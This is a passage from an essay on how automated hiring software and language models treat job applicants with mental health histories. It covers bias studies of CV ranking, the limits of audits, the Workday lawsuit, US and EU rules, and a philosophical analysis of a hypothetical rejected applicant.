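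Even Ana's writing style might reveal her mental health history. Lange, Koliousis and colleagues (2025), in *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*, think it extremely likely that a program could tell people with mental disorders from others by their writing style, even in a cover letter. This claim goes beyond the evidence, which comes largely from social media, speech and clinical interviews. They know of no study of how people with mental disorders write CVs, and most applicants follow a template or ask a chatbot for help. For someone like Ana, who is well, employment gaps are probably a much bigger problem than writing style.

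### Language models that rank candidates

Few experiments on language models examine a particular mental disorder. The most direct is *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). Its researchers took a graduate student's CV and made versions that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation, all connected with a named disability. They asked GPT-4 ten times to rank each version against the original. Each longer CV contained everything in the original plus these achievements, so it should have ranked higher every time.

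They then repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people and to value inclusion.

| Disability on the longer CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first after the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
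| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-4 didn't treat mental conditions consistently worse than physical ones at first, since deafness did about as badly as depression. Telling it to be fair raised wins for the three physical conditions from 8 to 22 out of 30, but those for depression and autism only from 2 to 5 out of 20. This is worrying for employers who hope to fix the problem with such instructions.

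The result also comes from only one CV, one job and a model that newer ones have long since replaced. The extra items on the CV, such as sitting on a panel about depression, signalled activism as well as a condition, whereas mentioning a hospital stay would signal only the condition. GPT-4 may therefore have been reacting partly to the activism.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, ran a much larger test, but of disability in general. They showed five small or older models three candidates who were identical except for their answer to a standard question about having a disability now or in the past. The definition covered depression and bipolar disorder along with cancer, diabetes and blindness, so the results can't show how the models treat any one condition. All five models most often chose the candidate who answered "no". Two models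 preferred the candidate who refused to answer to the one who answered "yes", but GPT-4o-mini least often chose the candidate who refused.

The models had to pick one candidate, so a very slight preference could decide almost every case. The test therefore shows the direction of the bias better than its size. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tests 18 models on anonymised CVs that still contain traces of people's backgrounds, offers one way to reduce this problem. It lets the model declare a tie, and runs each comparison twice, reversing the order of the CVs the second time.

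Asking models for their opinions gives more encouraging results. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put statements about work to ten models in twelve languages. All ten tended to answer that candidates with employment gaps are as capable as those without. But a model that gives this answer may still rank a CV with a gap below one without, just as managers who say they have no prejudice sometimes reject former patients.

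Findings about race don't transfer easily either. Keita and colleagues cite studies with conflicting findings about which groups models favour. In one, adding realistic details about the employer produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of black and female candidates. Developers have worked hard on racial bias and may have paid less attention to psychiatric histories.

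A useful test would take several hundred real CVs, add either a psychiatric hospital stay or a hospital stay for a broken hip, and have current models rank them for different jobs. It would also include versions with an unexplained gap, because most former patients would send a CV like that.

### Why audits can miss the problem

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring programs audited for bias every year. The audit must compare how often the program selects people of each sex and race, but it does not have to cover disability.

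Including it would be difficult. Suppose a program selects 20 per cent of applicants in general but only 15 per cent of those who mention depression, a drop about as large as the one in Norway. An auditor would need roughly 470 applicants with disclosed depression to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one applicant in 200 discloses it, the auditor would need more than 90,000 applications. Combining all mental disorders would give a larger sample but could hide differences between them. For example, a face-matching test might exclude autistic people and have no effect on people with past depression.

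People who disclose a mental health history are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who has one. Those with the most to lose keep quiet, so they are recorded as healthy. An employer that has stopped collecting health information in order to be fair has no health data to give an auditor.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by sending a program invented applications, as researchers do with employers. They can test thousands of pairs of applications without wasting a recruiter's time. But invented CVs contain only the signs of illness that the auditor thought of.

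Even equal selection rates don't show that a program chooses well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that outsiders rarely have a large set of CVs that has a known correct ranking and wasn't in the models' training data. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a low score is justified. The paper proposes a way of auditing programs that doesn't depend on a known ranking.

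The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits employers from needlessly screening out disabled people. Because this rule protects individuals as well as groups, one person can bring a claim without statistics about a whole group. But she first has to find out that a test was the reason she was rejected.

### Who answers for the software

Derek Mobley, a black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by the American company Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says some applications included tests likely to reveal a mental disorder.

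Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of those customers if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. In August 2026, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the suit could have far-reaching consequences.

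The ruling on agents matters to former patients because an employer may not know why a program it bought gave someone a low score. If only employers were liable, the supplier would have little reason to find out.

Mobley's suit relies on disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, criticises this retreat and argues that any screening device should still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The president's order didn't repeal any law, so applicants can still sue, but most people who have just been turned down for a job can't afford to.

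Some states have gone further. Under California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, a test, game or puzzle likely to reveal a disability can count as a medical inquiry, which is the point at issue in the complaint about Emotify. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, including on disabled people, and has required them to tell applicants that they use it. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require suppliers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by such systems, but in 2025 it postponed the start from February to the end of June 2026.

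The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Suppliers will have to check their training data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Since February 2025, the act has banned programs that infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban wouldn't obviously cover a test like Emotify, which asks applicants to judge other people's emotions, though an autistic applicant might find such a test a much greater obstacle than the banned software.

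### One program under the four views

Suppose the railway buys a program that deducts points for long employment gaps and for answers that suggest changeable moods. The program rejects everyone who scores below 60, and nobody reads their applications. Ana, who was out of work for eight months after her illness, scores 55.

On the control view, the program is flawed because it deducts the same points from Ana, who probably didn't choose her gap in work, as from a man who chose to spend eight months surfing. But the program could distinguish between them only if applicants had to explain why they stopped working, and that would bring back the question about health.

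On the relevance view, the supplier has to show that people with low scores drive less safely. If it can't, the deduction is as arbitrary as rejecting Dora. Even if it can, the railway already sends its drivers to a doctor, who could learn much more about Ana than her score reveals.

A single rejection may do Ana little harm if she can apply elsewhere. But if every railway buys the same program, her score of 55 shuts her out of the whole occupation. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued that such widespread exclusion is the main danger of arbitrary algorithms. Hellman's idea that discrimination demeans people is harder to apply here, because a score of 55 conveys no readable message, unlike an advertisement that says "no former psychiatric patients".

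A program has no goodwill or contempt, so a view based on motives has to be applied to the people behind it. The manager may like Ana and know nothing about her score. He is still at fault if he never asked how the program treats people who have been ill, because he gave their interests no thought. The program also left out her four years of driving buses, which are better evidence about her than the gap is.

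Rejecting Ana in this way is therefore wrong on all four views. A better test, such as an hour in a simulator for every applicant, with adjustments for those who need them, would be acceptable on all but the strict control view. On that view it would still be objectionable, because someone may react slowly through no fault of her own.

A defender of the relevance view and someone worried about social standing would disagree more if a large study found that drivers with a long gap in their CV had more accidents. The first could then let the program send those applicants to a doctor sooner, while the second might reply that former patients would again face questions that others don't. The railway could avoid much of that disagreement by sending every applicant to the doctor.
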